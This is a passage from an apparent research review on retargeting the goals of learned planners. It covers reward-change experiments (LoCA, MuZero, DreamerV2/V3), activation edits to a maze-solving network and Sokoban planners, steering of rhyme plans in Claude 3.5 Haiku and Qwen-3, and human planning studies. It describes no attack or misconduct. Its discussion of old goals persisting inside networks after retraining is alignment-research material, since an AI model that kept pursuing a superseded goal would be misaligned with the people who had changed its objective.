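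However, that guarantee applies only to the old reward, which is the one in the formula. The model only needs to predict a next state with the right value, even if it is the wrong state. Suppose two shops are both 5 minutes away, and the week's basket costs $60 in one and $42 in the other. If the reward counts only minutes, a model could treat them as the same shop without error. After the company switches to saving money, that model doesn't distinguish the cheaper shop from the other. The assistant may waste $18, but it saves no time by doing so. Merging the shops therefore makes the assistant worse at saving money without steering it toward its old goal.

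### A reward that changes in one place

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed an experiment to find out whether a planner can put old and new knowledge together after a reward changes. They based it on tests that neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit in people and animals, and called it Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. The experiment has three phases:

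1. Reaching T1 earns 4 points and reaching T2 earns 2. The agent practises from starting points all over the environment.
2. T1 now earns 1 point and T2 still earns 2. The agent starts only in a small zone around T1, which it can't leave, so it learns about the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The rewards stay at 1 and 2, and the agent again starts anywhere.

The agent gets no signal that the task has changed, and its movements work exactly as before. It could learn the way to T2 in the first phase and the drop in T1's reward in the second, which is all it needs to know. If it can combine the two, it should head for T2 from almost anywhere as soon as it leaves the zone.

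One version uses a grid of 25 by 4 squares and discounts rewards by 3% per step. At that rate, doubling a reward makes up for about 23 extra steps. T1 is therefore the better choice from nearly everywhere in the first phase, and T2 is in the second.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the scoring. They call a planner adaptive if it gets close to the best possible average reward in both of the first two phases, in test runs that start from positions throughout the environment. The first-phase requirement matters because a planner can do well in the second phase without adapting. In a related experiment, one setting did so largely because it had usually gone to T2 from the beginning.

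The first tests used three simple planners that store everything in tables, which rules out problems peculiar to neural networks. Each planner learns a world model, keeps a value for every square, and uses the model to recalculate one value at each time step. On a grid where a quarter of moves go in a random direction, all three did about equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second.

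| How far ahead the model predicts | Which square's value the planner recalculates | Adapts in the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Any square, at random | Yes |
| One step | The current square | No |
| Two steps | Any square, at random | No |

#### Old values in a correct model

The planner that recalculates only the current square has an accurate world model. It has learned what each move does and that T1 is now worth 1 point. But it is always near T1 during the second phase, so it recalculates values only there. Its values for the rest of the grid are still the ones it calculated when T1 was worth 4 points.

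These stale values are stored results of the old scoring. They contain the old goal, but they aren't part of the world model, and more planning is enough to replace them. The adaptive planner has the same kind of model and the same experience, and succeeds because it also recalculates the values of squares it isn't visiting. Van Seijen and colleagues got a similar result with a planner that recalculates all its values at every step. It headed for T2 right away, even when they made it learn its model ten times more slowly.

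Wan and colleagues think stale values are also part of MuZero's difficulty. MuZero stores the value estimates from its searches and later uses them as training targets. During the second phase, the stored targets for places outside the zone don't change. MuZero's reanalyse procedure, which searches old positions again with the latest network, might help if the new reward can propagate back through the values.

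#### A model that assumes the old policy

The two-step planner has a different problem. Its model takes the current square and one action and predicts where the agent will be two steps later. Someone has to choose the second action, and in the training data the agent's old policy chose it. If $\pi_A$ is that policy, the model learns

$$p_2(s''\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi_A(a'\mid s')\,p(s''\mid s',a').$$

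The world model's predictions now reflect the old policy. Recalculating values can't remove that influence, because every recalculation uses those predictions. To correct them, the planner needs new experience of the squares outside the zone.

Suppose the grid is a corridor with squares numbered from 0 to 10, T1 at 0 and T2 at 10. The old policy always goes left. From square 5, the model predicts that a first step left puts the agent on square 3 after two steps, and that a first step right puts it back on square 5, because the old policy would turn it around. According to the model, no first move from the middle of the corridor brings the agent closer to T2, even though the agent could keep walking right.

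The same thing could happen to the grocery assistant. It might have used the ring road only when the corner shop was closed, and always stopped at the supermarket because that was quicker than going on to the warehouse. A model that predicts only where such trips end would then predict a $48 bill for taking the ring road. The warehouse's $39 bill would never reach the planner, even though nobody pruned the warehouse and the ring road leads straight there.

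Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much this kind of model harms performance by counting the training steps a planner needed before it reliably reached T2, weighting each step by the share of test runs that failed. The table compares planners that started the new task from scratch with planners that had gone through the first two phases.

| How far ahead the model predicts | Cost when starting from scratch | Cost after the first two phases |
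|---|---|---|
| One step | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| Two steps | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| Five steps | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Looking further ahead made it easier to learn a single task, so developers have a reason to build models like this. But the five-step planner got no benefit at all from its earlier training. (All three planners recalculated only the current square, which is probably why the one-step planner's cost wasn't zero.)

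Of the failures in these experiments, this is the clearest case of an old goal surviving inside a world model, but it doesn't amount to a motive. The two-step table only records what the agent used to do, so it would still predict steps toward T1 if the 4 points had moved from T1 to some third place. A more sophisticated model might be different. If it had learned "after this, I take whichever road is quickest", its predictions would change with the traffic and keep following the old goal. None of these experiments used such a model.

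#### Planners that wander

Wan and colleagues found that the two planners that failed mostly moved back and forth without reaching either end state, and usually earned no reward. They did worse than Sarsa(λ), a learning method with no world model, which kept going to T1 as it had before the change and received the reduced reward of 1.

Wandering is a sign of incompetence, since it serves the old goal no better than the new one. This is true even of the two-step planner, whose model has the old policy built into it. A trace of the old goal in the world model is therefore not enough to make a planner pursue that goal. The trace can just as easily conflict with the planner's other parts and leave it going in circles.

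### PlaNet and DreamerV2

Wan and colleagues also tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, two systems that use neural networks and learn from images. DreamerV2 is a later version of Dreamer, and PlaNet is a related system that picks actions by trying out many sequences in its model. The task was to keep the tip of an arm made of two connected bars on one of two targets, which served as T1 and T2.

Neither system adapted in the second phase, because both kept learning from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, that still contained many visits to T1 from when it was worth 4 points. When the researchers emptied the buffer between phases, DreamerV2 correctly predicted 1 point for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else, including at T2. This is called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains only on new data.

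With the old data still in the buffer, DreamerV2 behaved as if it were pursuing its old goal, and even a much longer third phase didn't get it away from the worse target. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that DreamerV2 predicted about 2.5 points for T1 at the end of the second phase, which is what a network would predict if it averaged equal numbers of old and new visits. If a share $q$ of the visits are old, the average is $1+3q$, so T1 looks better than T2 as long as more than a third of the visits are old.

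But the error here was in the system's estimate of the reward. In retargeting terms, the new evaluation target was only partly in place. The LoCA experiments make the agent discover its new goal through experience, whereas a company that retargets its assistant can install the new target directly and everywhere at once. That would prevent the agent from mixing old and new rewards and from forgetting T2's reward. It would not correct a model that assumes the old policy or has hardly any data on the plans that now matter.

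### Searching MuZero's model without the prior

If a biased prior keeps a planner from finding good plans, replacing it with an even one so that the search looks everywhere works only if the world model predicts well everywhere. *What model does MuZero learn?* reports on 30 MuZero agents trained to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 trained to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 trained to play the Atari game Breakout.

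The researchers started from situations the agents had encountered and compared the model's predicted reward with the actual reward for every possible sequence of the next four actions, or eight in Cart Pole. In all three environments, the errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to get stronger with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied. Models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A planner using such a model could therefore consider an excellent plan but underestimate its reward.

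Next, the researchers searched these models with a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike. They replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so bad value estimates couldn't be responsible for the results. The search worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than with a perfect simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

The learned prior saved time and also kept the search in places where the learned model was accurate, because both the prior and the model's training data came from the agent's past choices. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt the search more in the learned model than in a perfect simulator, and extra simulations didn't quickly make up the difference. In Cart Pole, the model's errors along the paths that the search followed were also smaller with the learned prior than with a uniform one.

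Removing the prior is therefore not a simple fix for a planner with a new goal, because it exposes the search to the model's worst predictions. It also exposes the search to the worst value estimates, since the search that Hamrick and colleagues ran without the prior collapsed even with a perfect simulator. Either kind of error alone can apparently ruin the search, and a planner with a new goal may well have both.

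A moderate change to the prior may still help. Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a LoCA task in which an underpowered car had to either drive up a hill or come to a standstill at the bottom. They varied how much random noise the search mixed into the prior for its first move. MuZero's LoCA regret, measured as in the table for multi-step models, where lower is better, was about 5,900 at a noise setting of 0.1, 2,200 at 0.2 and 4,400 at 0.4. At 0.6 and above, MuZero no longer learned the right behaviour. Doubling the number of simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference. Even at the best setting MuZero didn't adapt immediately, but it did much better than Sarsa(λ), whose regret was 7,300.

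It's less clear how much of the trouble comes from value equivalence. Hamrick and colleagues trained a version of MuZero that also had to predict what it would observe. Its model was slightly more accurate, but the general pattern of their results stayed the same. This suggests that limited data may matter more than the narrow training objective. However, they didn't test a change of reward, which is when information irrelevant to the old goal would matter most.

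### Replacing the old data

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues fixed the failures of PlaNet and DreamerV2 by changing which experience the replay buffer discards. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest experience regardless of location, whereas theirs drops the oldest experience near the new one. New visits to T1 then replace old visits to T1, while experience of T2 and the rest of the environment remains. A network determines what counts as nearby by learning from random exploration which states are a few actions apart.

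With this change, called local forgetting, DreamerV2, PlaNet and a simpler planner called deep Dyna-Q all adapted in the second phase. On a small grid, deep Dyna-Q adapted with only about 25,600 stored experiences. With an ordinary buffer of 1.8 million, it came close to the best behaviour for a while and then got worse.

DreamerV2 and PlaNet learn from whole sequences of experience, so the researchers couldn't just remove single moments. They kept the old sequences and deleted only the outdated rewards. The systems could then keep learning how the arm moves from data gathered under the old rewards.

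Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided the environment into regions and gave each one its own partial model. The systems ended up with three regions, one for T1, one for T2 and one for everything else. When a system detects a reward that doesn't fit its past experience, it clears the old data for that region and retrains only that region's model. Keeping three complete models took three times as much memory and time as an ordinary system, but a version with one shared model and a separate reward predictor for each region took about the same. Both versions adapted faster than local forgetting did.

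In the version with less retraining, Alver and colleagues froze the whole model after the change, including the parts that predict movement, except for one reward predictor. The agent still learned to go to T2 instead of T1, which is good evidence that a world model can be neutral between goals. Any effect the old goal had on the frozen parts didn't prevent the agent from using the model to pursue a new one.

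The conditions in these experiments favor the model, though. In the first phase, the agent starts from points all over the environment, so it sees the route to T2 many times even though T1 gives more reward. The grocery assistant had no phase in which someone regularly dropped it off at the warehouse. The tasks are also short. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that the arm needs only about 25 actions on average to reach a target, and that exploring is easy in all their environments. They expect longer tasks to require better planning as well as better data.

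### Newer world models with new rewards

Tests of more recent systems give mixed results, and many change something other than the goal. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), DreamerV3 controlled a real scale-model car and adjusted within about 10,000 steps to an isolated change in how the car handled. The study leaves changes of reward to future work. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) did change the goal, by giving simulated robots new target speeds, and the standard Dreamer agent had trouble adapting. To check whether observation prediction had dominated the agent's training, the researchers gave reward prediction more weight.

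Training a world model to adapt seems to help it handle change. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents CLAW, in which a second network makes small adjustments to a world model using a few seconds of new data. CLAW handled changes in movement, in the robot's body and in reward better than retraining the model or giving it the new data as context. But CLAW is trained to adapt across a family of environments, so its success is only weak evidence about a model that has served just one goal.

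*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) gives a reason to keep the goal out of the model from the start. Its robot learns its reward from demonstrations, so the reward keeps changing early in training. Normally, errors in predicting reward and value don't affect how the robot's network represents what it sees. When the researchers let these errors affect the representation, it collapsed in four of five runs and the robot's successes fell by more than half.

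The same robot has both a planner and a learned policy that imitates good plans. While the reward was changing, the robot succeeded about 30 percentage points more often when it followed the planner than when it followed the policy. Once the reward settled, the policy did better. The policy had lagged behind the changing reward while planning with the model kept up, which is roughly what one would expect if a policy retains an old goal longer than a world model does.

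*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) reports the closest recent test of retargeting. Agents trained on a single goal, such as reaching the middle of the top-right room, then had to reach the opposite room. The five environments were two flat grids, two three-dimensional mazes and a version of Sokoban. DreamerV3 received its old experience relabelled with the new rewards, and trained a new reward predictor and a new policy inside its world model. With the rest of the model frozen, it failed in all five environments. When the whole model could change, it succeeded only in the smaller grid.

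The comparison agent was a modified DreamerV3 that has to calculate reward from a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates. Someone can then replace the reward formula by hand, which is almost literally retargeting. If the agent had received the correct coordinates throughout training, it adapted almost immediately in all five environments, even though it had also trained on only one goal.

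This doesn't prove that DreamerV3's model retained the old goal. DreamerV3 never reliably learned the original task in the larger grid or in Sokoban, so it may not have had a good model of either. Its rival also got extra information from the coordinates, so a version without them is a fairer comparison. That version had the same trouble with the same two original tasks and needed the same relabelled data, yet it adapted in four of the five environments. How a model connects facts to reward therefore seems to affect how easily it adapts to a new goal, although the researchers trained only three agents of each kind.

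Tamassia and colleagues also skipped the retraining and searched the modified model for ways to reach the new goal. With 256 simulations per move, the search succeeded in 75.6% of tests, against 79.3% with a perfect simulator, so errors in the world model lowered the success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Most failures came when the goal was far away. In the larger of the three-dimensional mazes, the search failed all nine of the hardest tests, because 256 simulations weren't enough to find a route without a learned proposer to suggest one.

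## What editing goals inside trained networks has shown

In most of the reward-change experiments, a system learned about its new goal from data. Wentworth's more direct proposal is to find the goal inside a trained network and change it by hand. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came close to this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, with a network that looks for cheese in mazes. Turner supervised the project.

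### A network with two destinations

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. It takes a picture of the maze as input and assigns a probability to each of the four moves and to staying put. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points. During training, the agent always started at the bottom left, and the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner, so heading for the corner worked about as well as heading for the cheese.

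When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner instead. In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes split at a fork, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The network chose the cheese less often when it was more steps from the fork, farther from the fork in a straight line, or farther from the corner. These three distances predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an efficient planner, since the agent can't walk through walls, but the network seems to respond to cheese that looks close.

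Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of the channels, high values appear where the cheese is. To check what these channels do, the researchers replaced the activations in them with ones from a different maze. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely action at the fork changed in 11% of 200 mazes. If it was in a different place, the action changed in 40%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, though apparently not only through it.

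Next, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value. The network often walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation, sometimes ignoring real cheese.

### What the retargeting score measures

To find out how well this works, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each open square in turn and calculated how likely the network was to walk straight there. If the shortest path takes $t$ steps and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability of the right action at step $i$, the score is

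$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path. Without the root, long paths would score badly just for being long. A network that gives the right action a probability of 0.9 at every step scores 0.9 whether the path has 5 steps or 50.

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one activation in channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

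A score of 0.647 doesn't mean the agent reaches its target 65% of the time. Suppose a path has ten steps, and the network gives the right action a probability of 0.99 on nine of them but only 0.01 at one fork. The score is 0.63, although the agent follows the whole path less than 1% of the time. Small differences in score also compound with each step, so over 20 steps, a network that scores 0.695 is about four times as likely to take the direct path as one that scores 0.647. Because the score covers only the path to the target, it can't be used to tell whether an agent that missed went to the old corner or got stuck.

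### An old pull or missed circuits

The pattern of failures is more informative. The farther a target square was from the path between the start and the top-right corner, the lower its score after an edit, though edits raised the score at every distance compared with the unedited network. In a related experiment, the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, and the agent usually went to the top right instead. Its mistakes took it toward the place where the cheese used to be, so it wasn't just lost.

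The old location may still attract the network, with the edits too weak to overcome that pull far from the corner. Or the researchers may have missed some of the circuits that respond to cheese, and so changed only part of the goal. There is good evidence that they did miss some, since real cheese worked better than any edit, and editing several channels worked better than editing one channel more strongly.

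But real cheese should activate every cheese circuit the network has, and the network still failed to reach it in more than a quarter of the mazes with a fork, so missed circuits can't be the whole explanation. The two problems probably make each other worse, because an incomplete edit creates a weak new goal that the old pull can more easily override.

The researchers altered a maze so that the agent could get farther into the top-right corner, and recorded how this changed the network's activations. Adding that difference to the activations strengthened the network's old tendency to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken that tendency. They made a similar "cheese vector" by comparing activations in a maze with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

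The pull toward the corner is a habit by the test that separates motives from habits. Training rewarded the network for reaching cheese in the corner, but the pull stays on the corner when the cheese moves. The habit is fairly flexible, since the network can find its way to the corner through mazes it has never seen, and Mini and colleagues count the corner as one of the network's goals.

The attraction to cheese does pass the test, at least when the cheese is nearby. This may depend on variety in training, since two other networks that had only found cheese in the top-right square or the 2 × 2 block there didn't pursue it when it was well away from the corner. In the main network, the edits redirected the attraction to cheese, so the behavior that visibly remained was mostly the habit. However, the scored experiments had no cheese in the maze, so they can't show how often the network would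 have gone to real cheese instead of following an edit.

The network is also not known to be a learned planner. It is a policy network that turns an image into action probabilities in a single pass through 15 convolutional layers. The researchers did not identify a separate search inside it, so they had no proposer whose bias they could measure.

The edit also did not clearly change the network's goal. A high value in channel 55 seems to work like a false sighting of cheese, just as subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Similarly, if the grocery assistant were given a false address for the corner shop, it would drive somewhere new, but its goal would still be to save time.

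### Changing the plan in Sokoban

The Sokoban networks do plan, so they are a better place to look for a goal that someone could replace. Their design, called DRC, runs three layers three times before each move and carries the results over to the next move. When researchers gave such a network extra computation by showing it the first picture ten times before letting it move, its solve rate improved by 4.7%.

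In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicts in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Together, these predictions map the agent's plan. The map becomes more accurate when the network has extra time to compute, and it changes when a route turns out to be blocked.

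The researchers then edited these plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the activation pattern that means "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for going the long way to the start of the long route. Edits to the agent's own route made it solve the level the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random patterns of similar size worked in no more than 34%.

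Here the researchers changed the plan and left the goal alone, which is the reverse of retargeting. The boxes still ended up on targets. The "never" pattern worked much like the grocery assistant's 15-minute rule, keeping the better route out of consideration so that the network took a worse one. The researchers reapplied the pattern at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would otherwise have gone back to the short route.

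### How the Sokoban network makes and drops plans

Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a similar network forms and drops plans, growing paths from the boxes and the targets until they meet.

In one example, a 20 × 20 level, the path growing back from the target reached a junction where it could continue upward or turn. The weights for going straight are stronger, so it went up, turned right at a wall and then ran into another wall. The second wall produced a negative value, which spread back along the path and weakened it. The other branch at the junction then took over and connected with the path from the box.

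When the researchers forced the wall's value to be positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. They tried similar edits on 512 levels, in places where the network normally erases part of a path. The edits prevented the erasure 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves, roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, and 49% of the time in the channels for nearer ones.

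The network's "down" and "right" channels suppress each other through certain weights. In a level with two equally good paths, deleting those weights left both paths active. The suppression appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps, so to retarget the search while it was still forming, as Wentworth suggested, developers would have had to start within the first 1% of training.

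The goal is hard to separate from plan generation here. The network has no length score that someone could replace to make it prefer long paths. They would have to change the weights that extend the paths, which are the same weights that propose plans.

Changing the destination might be easier. Eight channels mostly mark the locations of targets, and paths grow backward from them. Moving one of these marks to another square should make new paths grow from there, so the proposer would follow the new goal automatically. Wentworth's view predicts this for any goal that a search takes as an input. The input picture would still contain the real target, though, so the edit would have to override it at every step. Neither team appears to have tried this.

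Some of the network's preferences don't seem to serve any goal. When two paths are equally good, it may choose "down" over "right" because the weights for "down" happen to be slightly stronger. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. Anyone testing for traces of an old goal would have to distinguish them from quirks like these.

Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a DRC network that plays Mini PacMan and in a ResNet, a more ordinary type of network, that plays Sokoban. They consider it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

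### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models usually get their goals from a prompt, but researchers have also edited what a model is planning to write. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit".

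A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

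The researchers also activated features for unrelated words. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote a line ending in "night", but with the feature for "green" active, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the word they had planted, either "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time.

This comes closer to retargeting than the Sokoban edits do. The researchers changed the word the line had to end with, and the model wrote a sensible line that ended with it. The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in many other contexts, so the model's planning could take an ordinary concept as its target. Wentworth's procedure depends on something similar.

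But the last word of a line is only a subgoal. The model's task was to write a rhyming couplet, and "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". In Wentworth's terms, the researchers edited an inner call and left the outermost call unchanged. The 70% figure also leaves out what happened in the other 30% of cases. If those lines ended with the original rhyme, the old target was probably still guiding the model. If they ended with unrelated words, the edit may just have disrupted its writing. One published example ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so a line without the planted word could also be a partial success.

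Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method misses some features. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### When the old rhyme comes back

Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar experiment on the Qwen-3 models. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted the features for a different sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without any edit, the largest model rhymes correctly about 60% of the time, so the effect is fairly strong.

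Their evidence that the models seldom build a line toward its rhyme is a follow-up test. They removed the last word from each line and had the model fill it in while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often whether the edited or the original model had written the rest of the line. When they stopped steering and let the model complete a line it had begun under the edit, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

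The first line was still in the model's context, so the model could compute the old rhyme again. This suggests that an edit to a current plan may not last if the source of the plan remains, much as Turner's account implies for people's subgoals.

It's unclear how common this kind of planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Steering a model's activations could change its rhyme or its answer to a question. *Where's the Plan?* found much less of it in three model families. A probe could detect the coming rhyme in the activations at the line break in all three, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But replacing those activations with ones from another run had a substantial effect on only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept relying on the word they had to rhyme with.

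The methods may explain part of this disagreement. Steering adds a signal that researchers choose and can make as strong as they like, so it shows what a model can respond to. Replacing activations with ones from an ordinary run is a better test of what the model normally uses. Finding a readable goal therefore isn't enough for retargeting. In most of the models in *Where's the Plan?*, someone could have found the planned rhyme at the line break and replaced it with almost no effect.

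*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a strict definition of planning that requires an early representation of a later word to influence every word leading up to it. The Qwen-3 models mostly fail to meet this definition when they write couplets. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan, because it supplies the correct earlier words even when a model would have chosen badly. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from the words it chose, so it may be under more pressure to plan.

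### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have replaced only the evaluation target of a network's learned search and then measured how much the old goal still affected its plans. The Ant robot that kept 82% of its old reward after the score changed comes closer in some ways, but engineers wrote its search by hand.

A first version of the experiment could use a Sokoban network. Researchers could move the network's internal mark for one target to an empty square and record where the boxes go. If the network failed to push boxes to the new square and pushed them to the old target more often than to other squares, the old goal would still be steering it. If the misplaced boxes were scattered, the edit would only have made the network less competent. The researchers could then move the real target in the picture and see whether the misplaced boxes ended up at its new location.

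Even if they did, the cause could be an incomplete edit, as in the maze network. The old evaluation target might still affect the plan through channels the researchers hadn't changed. Attributing the result to the proposer would require showing that the edit had removed all of the old target. That may be impossible in a network where the same activations serve as both the plan and its score.

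## What people consider when their goal changes

Psychologists have given people an unfamiliar task and asked which options they had thought of. This is close to the missing experiment, and the results matter because both sides of the retargeting dispute use people as an example.

Wentworth's versatile colleague did a decent job of finding housing, shipping books and much else. The colleague did most of these tasks only once, and so had little chance to build up shortcuts for each. But a decent result doesn't show which plans the colleague never thought of, and those may have included much better ones.

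Wentworth grants that most people mostly act on stored answers, and adds that when pressed, they aren't sure what to aim their search at. He expects that a person with one goal wired into their search would pursue it single-mindedly, which ordinary people don't do.

Shah replied that something in a person decides which job to work on next. To retarget the person, an editor would have to replace that part with a fixed goal. Shah asked why, if a mind still works well after that, training wouldn't have made the same change, with reward as the fixed goal. Wentworth proposed replacing only the goal of the outermost call. Shah still expected trouble in retargeting an adult, because he thought search plays a minor role in both people and machines.

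### Giving up after a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers a planning game with six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed number of points. After learning the layout, the volunteers had to make two to eight moves from a random box and earn as many points as they could. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, so nobody could check them all.

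Most moves won or lost 20 points, and the best one won 140. The largest loss was 140, 100 or 70 points, depending on the group. In the 140-point group, there was always an equally good route that avoided the large loss, so people could ignore everything beyond it without lowering their total. In the other groups, ignoring those moves could lower their total substantially. For example, from one box, with three moves to make and a large loss of 70, the best route loses 70, loses 20 and then wins 140, for a total gain of 50 points. The best route that avoids the large loss loses 20 points overall.

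The researchers estimated how likely each volunteer was to stop looking ahead after an ordinary move and after a large loss. Forty of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop after a large loss. This extra pruning was about equally strong in all three groups, even though it didn't hurt one group's results and hurt the 70-point group's the most. Loss aversion couldn't explain the pruning. The volunteers weighed large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but the models still had to include pruning to account for their choices.

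But people in the 70-point group could apparently override the pruning rule when they had little else to work out. On the three-move problem above, they accepted the loss and collected the 140 points. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect in a similar game in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. In their pilot study, people stopped looking ahead about 20% of the time after an ordinary move and 45% of the time after a large loss. At those rates, a gain of 140 points right after a loss of 100 counts as only 77 points on average, so the route appears to lose 23 points when it actually gains 40.

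Their players saw each network only once, with all the payoffs visible, so they couldn't have learned to avoid particular boxes. The bias applies to large losses wherever they appear. However, the players' goal hadn't changed, and losing points was still bad. These experiments show a pruning rule that, like the grocery assistant's 15-minute rule, doesn't adapt when it leads to worse choices, but they don't show a rule left over from an abandoned goal.

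In the main study, 177 people played in chains of eight, and each player first saw the previous player's route. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm that readily considered routes beyond large losses. On networks where pruning lowered scores, the person who played right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players who hadn't followed it. The next player gained only about 13 points, which could be chance, and the gain then disappeared. People can evidently use a good plan that they wouldn't have proposed themselves. But they copied fewer of the algorithm's moves than of equally successful human moves, without knowing which were which, so the bias seems to affect what people accept as well as what they think of.

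#### Repeating the experiment

*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original game with 61 people and again found the extra pruning. It used only the 140-point loss, so it didn't retest whether people keep pruning when doing so lowers their score. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* used a loss of 70 points and also found pruning, which was stronger in people with the disorder. Jonathan Roiser, who worked on the original study, reports that in a later brain-imaging study every participant planned worse when the best sequence included a large loss.

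Two of the original findings have held up less well. Huys and colleagues found more pruning in volunteers with mild symptoms of depression, but Faulkner and colleagues found no link, although half their participants had depression.

The other finding is more relevant to retargeting. One box in the original game led to the 140-point gain, and moving there from a neighbouring box cost 20 points. With at least two moves left, the move was worth making, and people made it 90% of the time. With only one move left, they couldn't reach the gain, and the alternative move would have won them 20 points, but they still went to the box about 40% of the time. It looks as if the box stayed attractive because it had led to the gain before. But when Faulkner and colleagues added this kind of attraction to their model, the fit didn't improve enough to justify the extra complexity.

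### What comes to mind

*Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) argues that the options people think of already carry an "evaluative load". Someone wondering what to do this afternoon doesn't think of standing on their head or buying eight cans of tomatoes. If so, people have partly evaluated their options before comparing them, and the question is which goal they used to do it.

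Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, tested this in nine experiments with 3,972 people. In the first, participants imagined they had just had dental surgery and couldn't eat anything with seeds, anything chewy or anything moist. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. Afterwards they listed every dish that had come to mind, including ones they had immediately rejected, and rated each for how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the restrictions.

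| Rating | Above the middle of the scale | Below the middle |
|---|---|---|
| General liking, dishes that came to mind | 66% | 13% |
| Suitability, dishes that came to mind | 49% | 33% |
| Suitability, dishes people chose | 85% | 3% |

People mostly thought of dishes they liked and then picked one that suited the restrictions. General liking had about three times as much effect as suitability on what came to mind. Suitability may have had some effect because people can search their memory for something dry or crisp. Once a dish had come to mind, there was no sign that general liking made people more likely to choose it. In another version, participants also rated how often they ate each dish. Liking predicted what came to mind much better than frequency did, so people weren't just listing the dishes they ate most often.

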